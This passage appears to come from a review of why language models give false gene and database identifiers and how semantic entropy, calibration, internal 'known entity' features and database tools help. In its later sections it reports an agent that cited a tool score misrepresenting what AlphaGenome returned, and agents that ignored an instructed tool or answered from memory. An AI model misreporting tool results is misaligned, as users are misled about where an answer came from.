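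Comparing a model's answers for different genes does not reveal learned errors. A model that has wrongly linked ACAT1 to the identifier of HNRNPD could give that identifier every time it is asked about ACAT1 and for no other gene. Consistent errors do occur. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer SimpleQA questions only if two attempts agreed, about a third of its wrong answers remained.

### How consistently models repeat identifiers

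Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, studied how consistently language models answer when asked for biological identifiers. They first asked four models for the identifiers of all 42,854 terms in the Gene Ontology and all 15,543 in Uberon, a catalogue of animal anatomy. They also asked for 11,494 disease codes from the World Health Organization's ICD-10. GPT-4 did best, correctly answering 12.7% of the questions for the Gene Ontology, 1.3% for Uberon and 37.5% for ICD-10.

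Each of the four models repeated identifiers across many different terms. GPT-4 used only 12,308 different identifiers for the whole Gene Ontology. Each identifier belongs to one term, so at most 12,308 of its answers (29%) could be right. A tester could work this out without looking up any of them. Pythia-12B, a small open model, gave only 30 different identifiers for all the Uberon terms.

Most of these reused identifiers were real. Only 7.6% of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology answers were identifiers that did not exist, which fits Forero's finding that most wrong Ensembl identifiers belonged to other genes. In the three weaker models, the most repeated Gene Ontology identifiers also tended to appear often on the web with their terms. A model's default answer can therefore be an identifier it saw often in training.

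Bombieri and colleagues then measured how much three of the models changed their answers to the same question. If a model gives U different answers in M attempts, its "prediction invariance" is:

PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

This equals 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they all differ. The researchers used 1,000 terms each from the Gene Ontology and ICD-10, in 50 groups ranging from rare to common on the web. They repeated the questions in three ways:

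- Ten times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable one.
- Eleven times, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in equal steps.
- Once each in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish, leaving the term itself in English.

Repeating the question at temperature 0 did not reveal guesses, because the models nearly always gave the same answer whether or not it was right. Varying the temperature or the language worked better. Groups of terms with more consistent answers also had more correct answers, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.95 for temperature and 0.54 to 0.85 for language. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that an answer that stays the same under these changes is evidence of memorization.

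That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations compare averages for groups of 20 terms. Answers about common terms were both more consistent and more accurate, which could produce a high correlation even if consistency was a poor guide to whether any one answer was right. The results do not show how often a consistent answer about a rare term is right, which a user would most want to know.

Rewording the question is another possible test. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording changed the answers of Llama 2's chat model more than those of its base model, and suggests that post-training may tie a model's answers too closely to particular phrasings. A chatbot that gives the same identifier ten times for one wording may therefore give a different one when the user rephrases the question.

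### Semantic entropy

Prediction invariance ignores how often each answer appears. If a model gives two different identifiers in ten attempts, it gets the same score whether they split nine to one or five to five. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, takes these frequencies into account. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
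2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model checks.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The formula for the last step is:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × ln P(c | x), summed over every meaning c

Here x is the question and P(c | x) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers with that meaning can be used to estimate P(c | x), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

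Suppose a tester asks ten times for the Ensembl identifier of ACAT1:

| The ten answers | Prediction invariance | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Nine of one identifier, one of another | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Five of one identifier, five of another | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Six of one, two of another, two that appear once | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| All different | 0 | 2.30 |

For the second row, the calculation is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33. With this method, ten samples cannot give a value above 2.30, so a model choosing evenly among a thousand identifiers would get nearly the same value as one choosing evenly among a million.

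Identifiers are easy to group because two that differ by one digit are different answers. Locations are harder because one correct answer can be more specific than another. "17p13.1" is a band on chromosome 17, so it implies "chromosome 17", but "chromosome 17" does not imply "17p13.1". The method would therefore put them in separate groups and make a model that had stored TP53's location look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar false alarm for a question about a launch date, when some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

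Researchers tested semantic entropy with six models on five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a method assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.79. The same calculation without the grouping averaged 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.70.

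One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids (fats and related molecules). In different answers, Llama 2 linked it to cell growth, cell movement, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, and the breakdown of fats. The answers were fluent and specific, but their entropy was high, so the method correctly flagged them.

Measuring entropy across repeated answers would not flag an identifier that a model gives by default. In a 2024 University of Oxford statement, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The reused Gene Ontology identifiers suggest that such mistakes could be common for arbitrary codes, at least at low temperatures. High entropy also doesn't prove that a model cannot produce the right identifier, since Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found cases where it appeared in only a few of 50 samples.

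### Whether confidence matches accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives in seven out of ten attempts are right about 70% of the time.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the most common meaning. They used four sets of questions and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering often were not.

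The researchers' explanation is similar to the argument that pretraining favors calibration, but it also requires the model to be able to predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. This is much harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

Seven matching answers out of ten from a chatbot are therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a base model. Calibration also depends on the questions, so a model well calibrated on trivia could be badly calibrated on Gene Ontology identifiers, particularly if it gives the same few identifiers for many terms.

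Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over the groups b

Here n_b is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 identifiers with 90% confidence and gets 30 right, then gives 40 with 20% confidence and gets 4 right. Its error is 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.28.

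A model's calibration error can be low even when its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 1% of Ensembl conversions right and gives every answer 1% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Users would rightly distrust its answers, but the scores wouldn't help them find the few correct ones.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

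Token probabilities can show how confident a model is from a single answer. Suppose a model writes an Ensembl identifier in six tokens. The first four, which spell out ENSG and the leading digits, are nearly certain, but the last two have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The probability of the whole identifier is about 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001.

Some methods average over the tokens so that long answers do not look less certain just because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues do this in their standard version of semantic entropy, although they note that it has little theoretical support. In the example, the average (the sixth root of 0.001) is 0.32, so an identifier with a one in a thousand chance of appearing looks fairly likely. Averaging preserves the ranking of identifiers with the same number of tokens, but the average is misleading as a probability.

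Post-training usually makes token probabilities a less reliable guide. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They calculated calibration error from the probabilities each model assigned to all four options.

| Model | Right, base | Right, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
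|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Post-training itself caused most of the increase in calibration error. The chat format, with separate turns for the user and the assistant, accounted for only about a sixth of it.

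Results were worse when the models were asked how sure they were. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options, and the post-trained models had an average error of 0.61. The test is demanding because three of the four options are wrong. A model that said 90% for every option would have an error of 0.65, so these models evidently gave high percentages to many wrong options.

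The models were also less confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's message than when the prompt presented it as their own. The average drop was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and it improved calibration. A user could try something similar by pasting an identifier into a new chat and asking whether it is correct. But a model that has not stored the pairing cannot check it, so it may just become less confident about right and wrong identifiers alike.

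*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training harms calibration because developers optimize what they measure, which is mostly accuracy. However, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) found that post-training a model with its own token probabilities as a reward improved calibration on math and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

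Other work concerns the confidence a model states before it answers. *Position* (2026) proposes comparing this estimate with how often the model answers the same question correctly over many attempts. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training that rewards accurate estimates both before and after reasoning. An accurate estimate in advance would be especially useful for database questions, because a program could look up the record whenever the estimate was low.

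### Signals that a name is familiar

A model's internal state may contain information about its knowledge that does not appear in its answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. These programs break down the numbers inside a model into patterns, only a few of which are active at a time.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They calculated how much more often each pattern was active on one group than the other, and kept the patterns that separated the groups well for all four types of name.

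One pattern responded to familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another to unfamiliar ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then changed the strength of these patterns to see whether this affected the answers. When they amplified the "unknown" pattern, the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing it made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the "known" pattern made the model invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

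The removal experiment is better evidence than the amplification experiment that the pattern normally contributes to refusals. To amplify the pattern, the researchers added a signal about twice as large as the model's usual internal values. The result shows that the pattern can cause a refusal, but it is weaker evidence of the pattern's effect at normal strength.

The internal signal was also more informative than the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

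Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default. When the model recognizes a name, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. The model correctly declined to say what sport a man called Michael Batkin plays, but when the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it said chess.

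The same thing can happen without any intervention. According to Anthropic, the model may recognize a name but have no other information about the person. Recognizing the name can still turn off the default refusal, and the model then makes up an answer. The researchers caution that their method captures only part of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### How a familiar gene could lead to a false identifier

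The same mechanism might explain some false gene identifiers, although this is an inference from studies of people, films, cities and songs rather than genes. TP53 appears in many papers, so a model will probably recognize it. If recognition turns off the tendency to decline, the model will answer questions about both the gene's function and its Ensembl identifier, even though it may have stored only the function.

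This is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right. Their "known" pattern therefore indicates that the model can recall something about the subject, but not necessarily the particular fact in the question. A gene would probably count as known if the model had stored its function and disease links but not its identifier.

This explanation fits Forero's test, which gave chatbots gene symbols and asked for identifiers. It fits GeneTuring's conversion task less well, because that task provides an Ensembl identifier instead of a familiar gene name. The model might treat the identifier's format as familiar, or it might answer for some other reason.

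Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test the idea on, because without fine-tuning it knew many gene symbols but almost no HGNC numbers. Researchers could ask it for the numbers of well-known genes, obscure genes and invented ones. If recognition encourages guessing, the model should decline to answer less often for the well-known genes, even though it rarely knows their numbers. Weakening the "known" pattern should then make it decline more often.

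A signal tied to the question might be more useful for catching false identifiers. Ferrando and colleagues found another pattern that tended to be more active just before a wrong answer. In a small Gemma chat model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It requires only one reading of the model's internal state, rather than the repeated answers that semantic entropy needs, but users of closed models cannot see that state. Training a detector on gene–identifier questions would show whether such a signal can distinguish a stored identifier from one the model gives by default.

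## The same questions with and without database access

Signals inside a model can suggest that an identifier is a guess, but giving the model the database and asking again shows more directly what it was missing. If it answers a question wrongly on its own and correctly with the record, it could interpret the question but couldn't reproduce the record from memory. A proper experiment would change only the access and keep the model version, question, settings and scoring the same, but few published comparisons do this.

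### How GeneGPT calls a database

GeneGPT, which Jin and colleagues built in 2023, uses Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex writes web addresses that NCBI's servers treat as requests. Some search NCBI's databases or fetch records from them, and others submit a sequence to BLAST.

The prompt contains a short instruction, documentation for the two services, four worked examples and the question. One example asks for the official symbol of LMP10. The first request searches the gene database for "LMP10", and NCBI's reply lists three record numbers. A second request fetches those records, which are a mouse gene, the human gene PSMB10 (with LMP10 among its aliases) and an old entry that NCBI has replaced with the PSMB10 record. The example ends with the answer, PSMB10. An arrow separates each request from its reply.

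When Codex gets a new question, it follows the same pattern:

1. It writes a request, one token at a time, and then an arrow.
2. A separate program detects the arrow, pauses the model and sends the request to NCBI.
3. The program adds NCBI's reply to the text.
4. Codex continues from the longer text, writing either another request or an answer.
5. When Codex writes a blank line, the program stops it and extracts the answer.

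Codex generates text the same way a model without tools does. But by the time it writes the gene symbol, the symbol already appears in the database's reply, so Codex can copy it instead of recalling it.

### What GeneGPT's scores show

GeneGPT averaged 0.83 on nine GeneTuring tasks, compared with 0.12 for ChatGPT. The GeneGPT scores here are for a "slim" version with only two of the worked examples and no documentation. Jin and colleagues also list scores for New Bing, a Microsoft chatbot that could search the web.

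| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT (slim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene alias | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Gene name conversion | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Gene location | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SNP location | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gene–SNP association | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene–disease association | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Protein-coding genes | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human alignment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
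| Species | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

GeneGPT and ChatGPT differed in more than database access. They use different models, and Jin and colleagues did not test GeneGPT's model, Codex, without the database. GeneGPT also received worked examples, some from GeneTuring itself, while the other models received none. The scoring also differed, probably in ChatGPT's favor, because people graded its answers by hand while GeneGPT's had to match the answer key exactly.

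These differences can't plausibly explain the rise from 0 to 1.00 on gene–SNP association, because a better prompt wouldn't give a model the information it needs to match a random rs number to its gene. The differences matter more for the protein-coding questions, where guessing alone gets about half the points.

Jin and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt GeneGPT needs. With only the documentation for one service, it failed every task. With only the LMP10 example, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except the two alignment tasks, for which the BLAST example alone was enough. The slim version, which combines these two examples, scored slightly higher than the full prompt (0.83 against 0.80).

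*SANE Schema-aware Natural-language Evaluation of Biological Data* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that writes queries for a biological database. The model answered 97.2% of questions correctly when given worked examples, but 29.9% when given only a description of how the database is organized. A model with access to the right database can therefore still fail because it writes incorrect queries.

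### Repeating GeneGPT with a newer model

OpenAI has since retired the models that GeneGPT used. Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt GeneGPT with GPT-4o-mini in two versions. The first kept GeneGPT's arrow notation and averaged about 0.67 over the nine tasks. The second used newer software that lets the model alternate between reasoning and calling tools, and it averaged about 0.78.

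The version with the arrow scored 0.07 on human alignment, compared with 0.42 for the system it copied. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write requests in the expected format, and when it did, the system got stuck in a loop and never produced an answer. Both versions used the same model and could reach the same databases, so the gap must come from how they handled the calls and replies.

Abedini and colleagues also built GenomAgent, a system that divides the work among several specialized agents and searches other databases as well as NCBI's. It scored 0.93. They note that they cannot attribute the gain to any one design choice because they did not test the parts separately.

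### GPT-4o with and without web search

In the 2025 GeneTuring tests, Shang and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 99% of the Ensembl conversion answers wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Web access also substantially reduced its error rates on gene aliases and gene locations, but made little difference on the two SNP tasks.

Shang and colleagues suggest that gene names and identifiers appear on many web pages, while most SNPs are rare variants with little written about them. New Bing's scores show the same pattern. NCBI has a web page for each SNP, so the problem is probably that general search engines don't lead a model to it.

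The two conditions in this comparison also differed in more than web access. Shang and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o through the API for one and the ChatGPT website for the other. The website adds its own instructions and may have run a different version of the model. A change from 99% wrong to 99% right is far too large to be explained by these differences, but they could account for part of a smaller change. On the two programming tasks, the questions were also worded differently. The model could explain its code on the website but had to give only Python code through the API, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of web access.

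### SeqSnap and the alignment tasks

SeqSnap, which Shang and colleagues built from GPT-4o, gives the model less to do than GeneGPT does. GPT-4o classifies the question by type. A program then sends the sequence to BLAST if the question is about an alignment, or queries NCBI's databases if it is about a SNP or a set of coordinates. GPT-4o then summarizes the result.

SeqSnap named the right chromosome for 92% of the human DNA fragments and the right species for 85% of the mixed ones. It correctly answered every question on SNP location, gene–SNP association and DNA extraction.

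GeneGPT did almost as well on the two alignment tasks, scoring 91% and 84%, although Shang and colleagues ran it on the much weaker GPT-3.5. Without tools, GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on both. The two GPT-3.5 conditions used slightly different versions of the model and very different prompts, but they are still more comparable than Codex and ChatGPT. These results suggest that success at alignment depends much more on access to BLAST than on which model is used.

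SeqSnap did much worse on Ensembl conversion. According to Shang and colleagues, every system had a high hallucination rate on that task except GPT-4o with web access and the slim version of GeneGPT. SeqSnap probably did badly because its workflow, as they describe it, has no step for looking up a gene identifier. GPT-4o probably answered from memory, as it does without tools. A user who knows that a chatbot is connected to NCBI could easily assume that it looked up the identifier.

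### Database questions in LABBench2

DbQA2, LABBench2's set of 86 obscure database questions, is a harder test than GeneTuring because its answers come from many data sources. Laurent and colleagues explain that the database questions in the older LAB-Bench were among its hardest because few models could search at the time.

Without tools, GPT-5.2 answered six questions correctly (7.0%) in the original tests and five (5.8%) in a rerun. The highest score on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard is Gemini 3 Pro's 45.3%, or 39 correct answers. That run very probably used tools, given how poorly models do without them, but the leaderboard's summary does not specify this.

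Even the best model therefore missed more than half of the questions. Top scores were much higher when the answer was in a document, at 93% for clinical trials, 91% for patents and 85% for research papers. Laurent and colleagues point out that a database question requires finding the right record among others with similar names and working out how the database is organized. DbQA2's questions are also obscure, which may account for some of the gap.

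GPT-5.2's average score across the benchmark rose from 0.345 without tools to 0.609 with them, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.349 to 0.519. But the leaderboard labels the runs with tools "Tools + high", meaning high reasoning effort, and the others "Base", so part of the gain could come from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning could help with a calculation, though it would not help a model recall an obscure database record.

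SeqQA2, the set of questions about DNA and protein sequences, includes a cleaner comparison in which only the source of the sequence changes. For many of the questions, the researchers could put the sequence in the prompt, supply it as a file or make the model retrieve it.

Models did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file, though GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with files are misleadingly low because it could not accept the right file types. When models had to retrieve the sequence, they did very poorly, even with tools. When the researchers supplied the sequence, tools helped a lot and narrowed the differences between models. Laurent and colleagues think this is because the models could run code, which handles every letter exactly. Running code fixes calculation mistakes, but it doesn't help a model that never finds the right sequence.

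### Searching the wrong kind of source

A search tool helps only if it searches the source that contains the answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes a tool that finds relevant passages in biology papers. The tool raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 91 open questions about details in papers from 17.6% to 78.9%, while ordinary web search raised it to 70.3%.

The same tool did not help GPT-5.4 with the database questions in the older LAB-Bench. The model answered 37.5% correctly without the tool and 36.2% with it. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell slightly, from 20.0% to 17.7%, but its wrong answers dropped from about 27% to 15% because it declined to answer more often. The runs with the tool used only the public questions, about 80% of the total, so differences of a point or two mean little.

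*AI for Biologists* (2026) describes a similar contrast for a language model with and without Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The language model classified genetic variants as harmful or harmless from their DNA with 49% accuracy alone and 80% with Evo 2's help. When the question described the affected gene and pathway in words and asked which disease the variant causes, the language model scored 90% alone, and adding DNA models made little difference.

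### A dedicated tool for counting viral sequences

Of these studies, *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of database access with recent models. The researchers gave six AI agents 120 requests to count the sequences in NCBI's virus collection that met certain conditions, such as coming from Lassa virus samples collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Each agent tried every request three times. The researchers then repeated the test, telling the same agents to use gget virus, a program written for this kind of search.

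| Agent | Correct with its usual tools | Correct with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (uses Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

These agents could reach NCBI even without the specialized program. The GPT and Claude models, for example, could search the web and run code. The test therefore compares general with specialized access to the data, and does not measure what the agents could do from memory. Newer models needed the specialized program much less, but it still reduced GPT-5.5's errors from about 9% of its attempts to one error in 360 attempts.

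Without gget virus, agents often stopped before downloading all the records, which NCBI's interface returns in batches of up to 1,000. They also misapplied filters, and accuracy fell sharply when a request had more than three or four conditions. In one case, three influenza sequences from Korea had an empty location field and "Asia" as their region. Korea appeared only in the virus names.

The test may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of gget virus. Nasri and colleagues got the correct counts by entering each request on NCBI's website, and they designed gget virus to imitate that site's filters. An agent that interpreted a filter differently but reasonably would still be marked wrong.

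### How a model can go wrong with a database

Jin and colleagues sorted GeneGPT's errors by cause, including those on GeneHop, a set of 150 questions that each take several steps, such as finding the gene associated with a SNP and then looking up its function. On GeneHop, GeneGPT averaged 0.50 and New Bing averaged 0.24.

| Cause of the error | Nine GeneTuring tasks | GeneHop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong database or service, or none | 15 | 4 |
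| Right service, wrong details in the request | 1 | 37 |
| Failure to find the answer in the reply | 10 | 38 |
| Answer not in NCBI's databases | 27 | 5 |
| Other, mostly alignment problems | 48 | 1 |

All 15 wrong-database errors that GeneGPT made on GeneTuring were on gene–disease questions, where it sometimes searched the gene database instead of OMIM. The slim version's prompt had no example that used OMIM, which probably explains many of these errors.

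On GeneHop, most errors came from badly written requests and misread replies. Each extra step adds another chance of error.

Newer models also write faulty requests. *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,408 questions that require a call to NCBI, Ensembl or UniProt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's calls returned usable data 89% of the time, but GPT-5.1's did so only 64% of the time overall and 17% for NCBI.

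In one example, a user asked which genetic variants tend to occur together in a goat population. Claude entered the species as "goat", but Ensembl expects "capra_hircus" and returned an error. This kind of failure is at least visible, and the model can use the error message to try again. But it can also answer from memory instead, which leaves the user no better off than with direct prompting.

An error is harder to notice when the request works but retrieves the wrong data. Gao and colleagues describe calls to Ensembl that request related genes without specifying the species, so the reply concerns a different organism from the one the user meant. The answer would then be wrong even though it came from a real record.

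Training can prevent many of these errors. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small, 4-billion-parameter model on examples of correct calls, 98% of its calls returned data. They then had GPT-5.1 answer the test questions with and without the data this model retrieved. Human raters preferred the answers with data for 75% of the questions and those without for 6%. This comparison keeps the answering model the same but favors database access, because the researchers wrote the questions to fit data they had already retrieved.

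A model can also misreport what a tool returned. *AI for Biologists* describes an agent that had to find the gene responsible for a variant's effect on cholesterol. It chose SORT1 and cited a high score from AlphaGenome, a program that predicts the effects of variants. Experiments have confirmed that SORT1 is the right gene, but AlphaGenome had given two other genes higher scores. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a success for the tool. To find out whether an answer came from a tool, a tester has to compare it with what the tool returned.

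Agents sometimes ignore a tool they have been told to use. GPT-5.2 Pro did not use gget virus in 25 of its 360 attempts. Other agents ran the program correctly but then introduced errors by filtering the result again. Nasri and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from how agents used the program or processed its output.

### Checking answers after retrieval

Because errors remain, some systems add a check after the model answers. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) tested checks on agents that query UniProt and Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions. The agents correctly answered only 9% to 12% of the questions written by people. A second language model, acting as a judge, caught 53% of the wrong answers in one set of questions and 30% in another.

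Checking a claim against published papers can work better. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports a test on 419 claims about how proteins and other molecules in the body interact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. With a single prompt, it agreed with experts on 51% of the claims when given passages from two general literature searches, and on 66% when given passages from the Librarian tool. A more elaborate system that could search repeatedly with the same tool reached 80%.

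Identifiers are much easier to check than claims like these, because a program can compare them with the record exactly.
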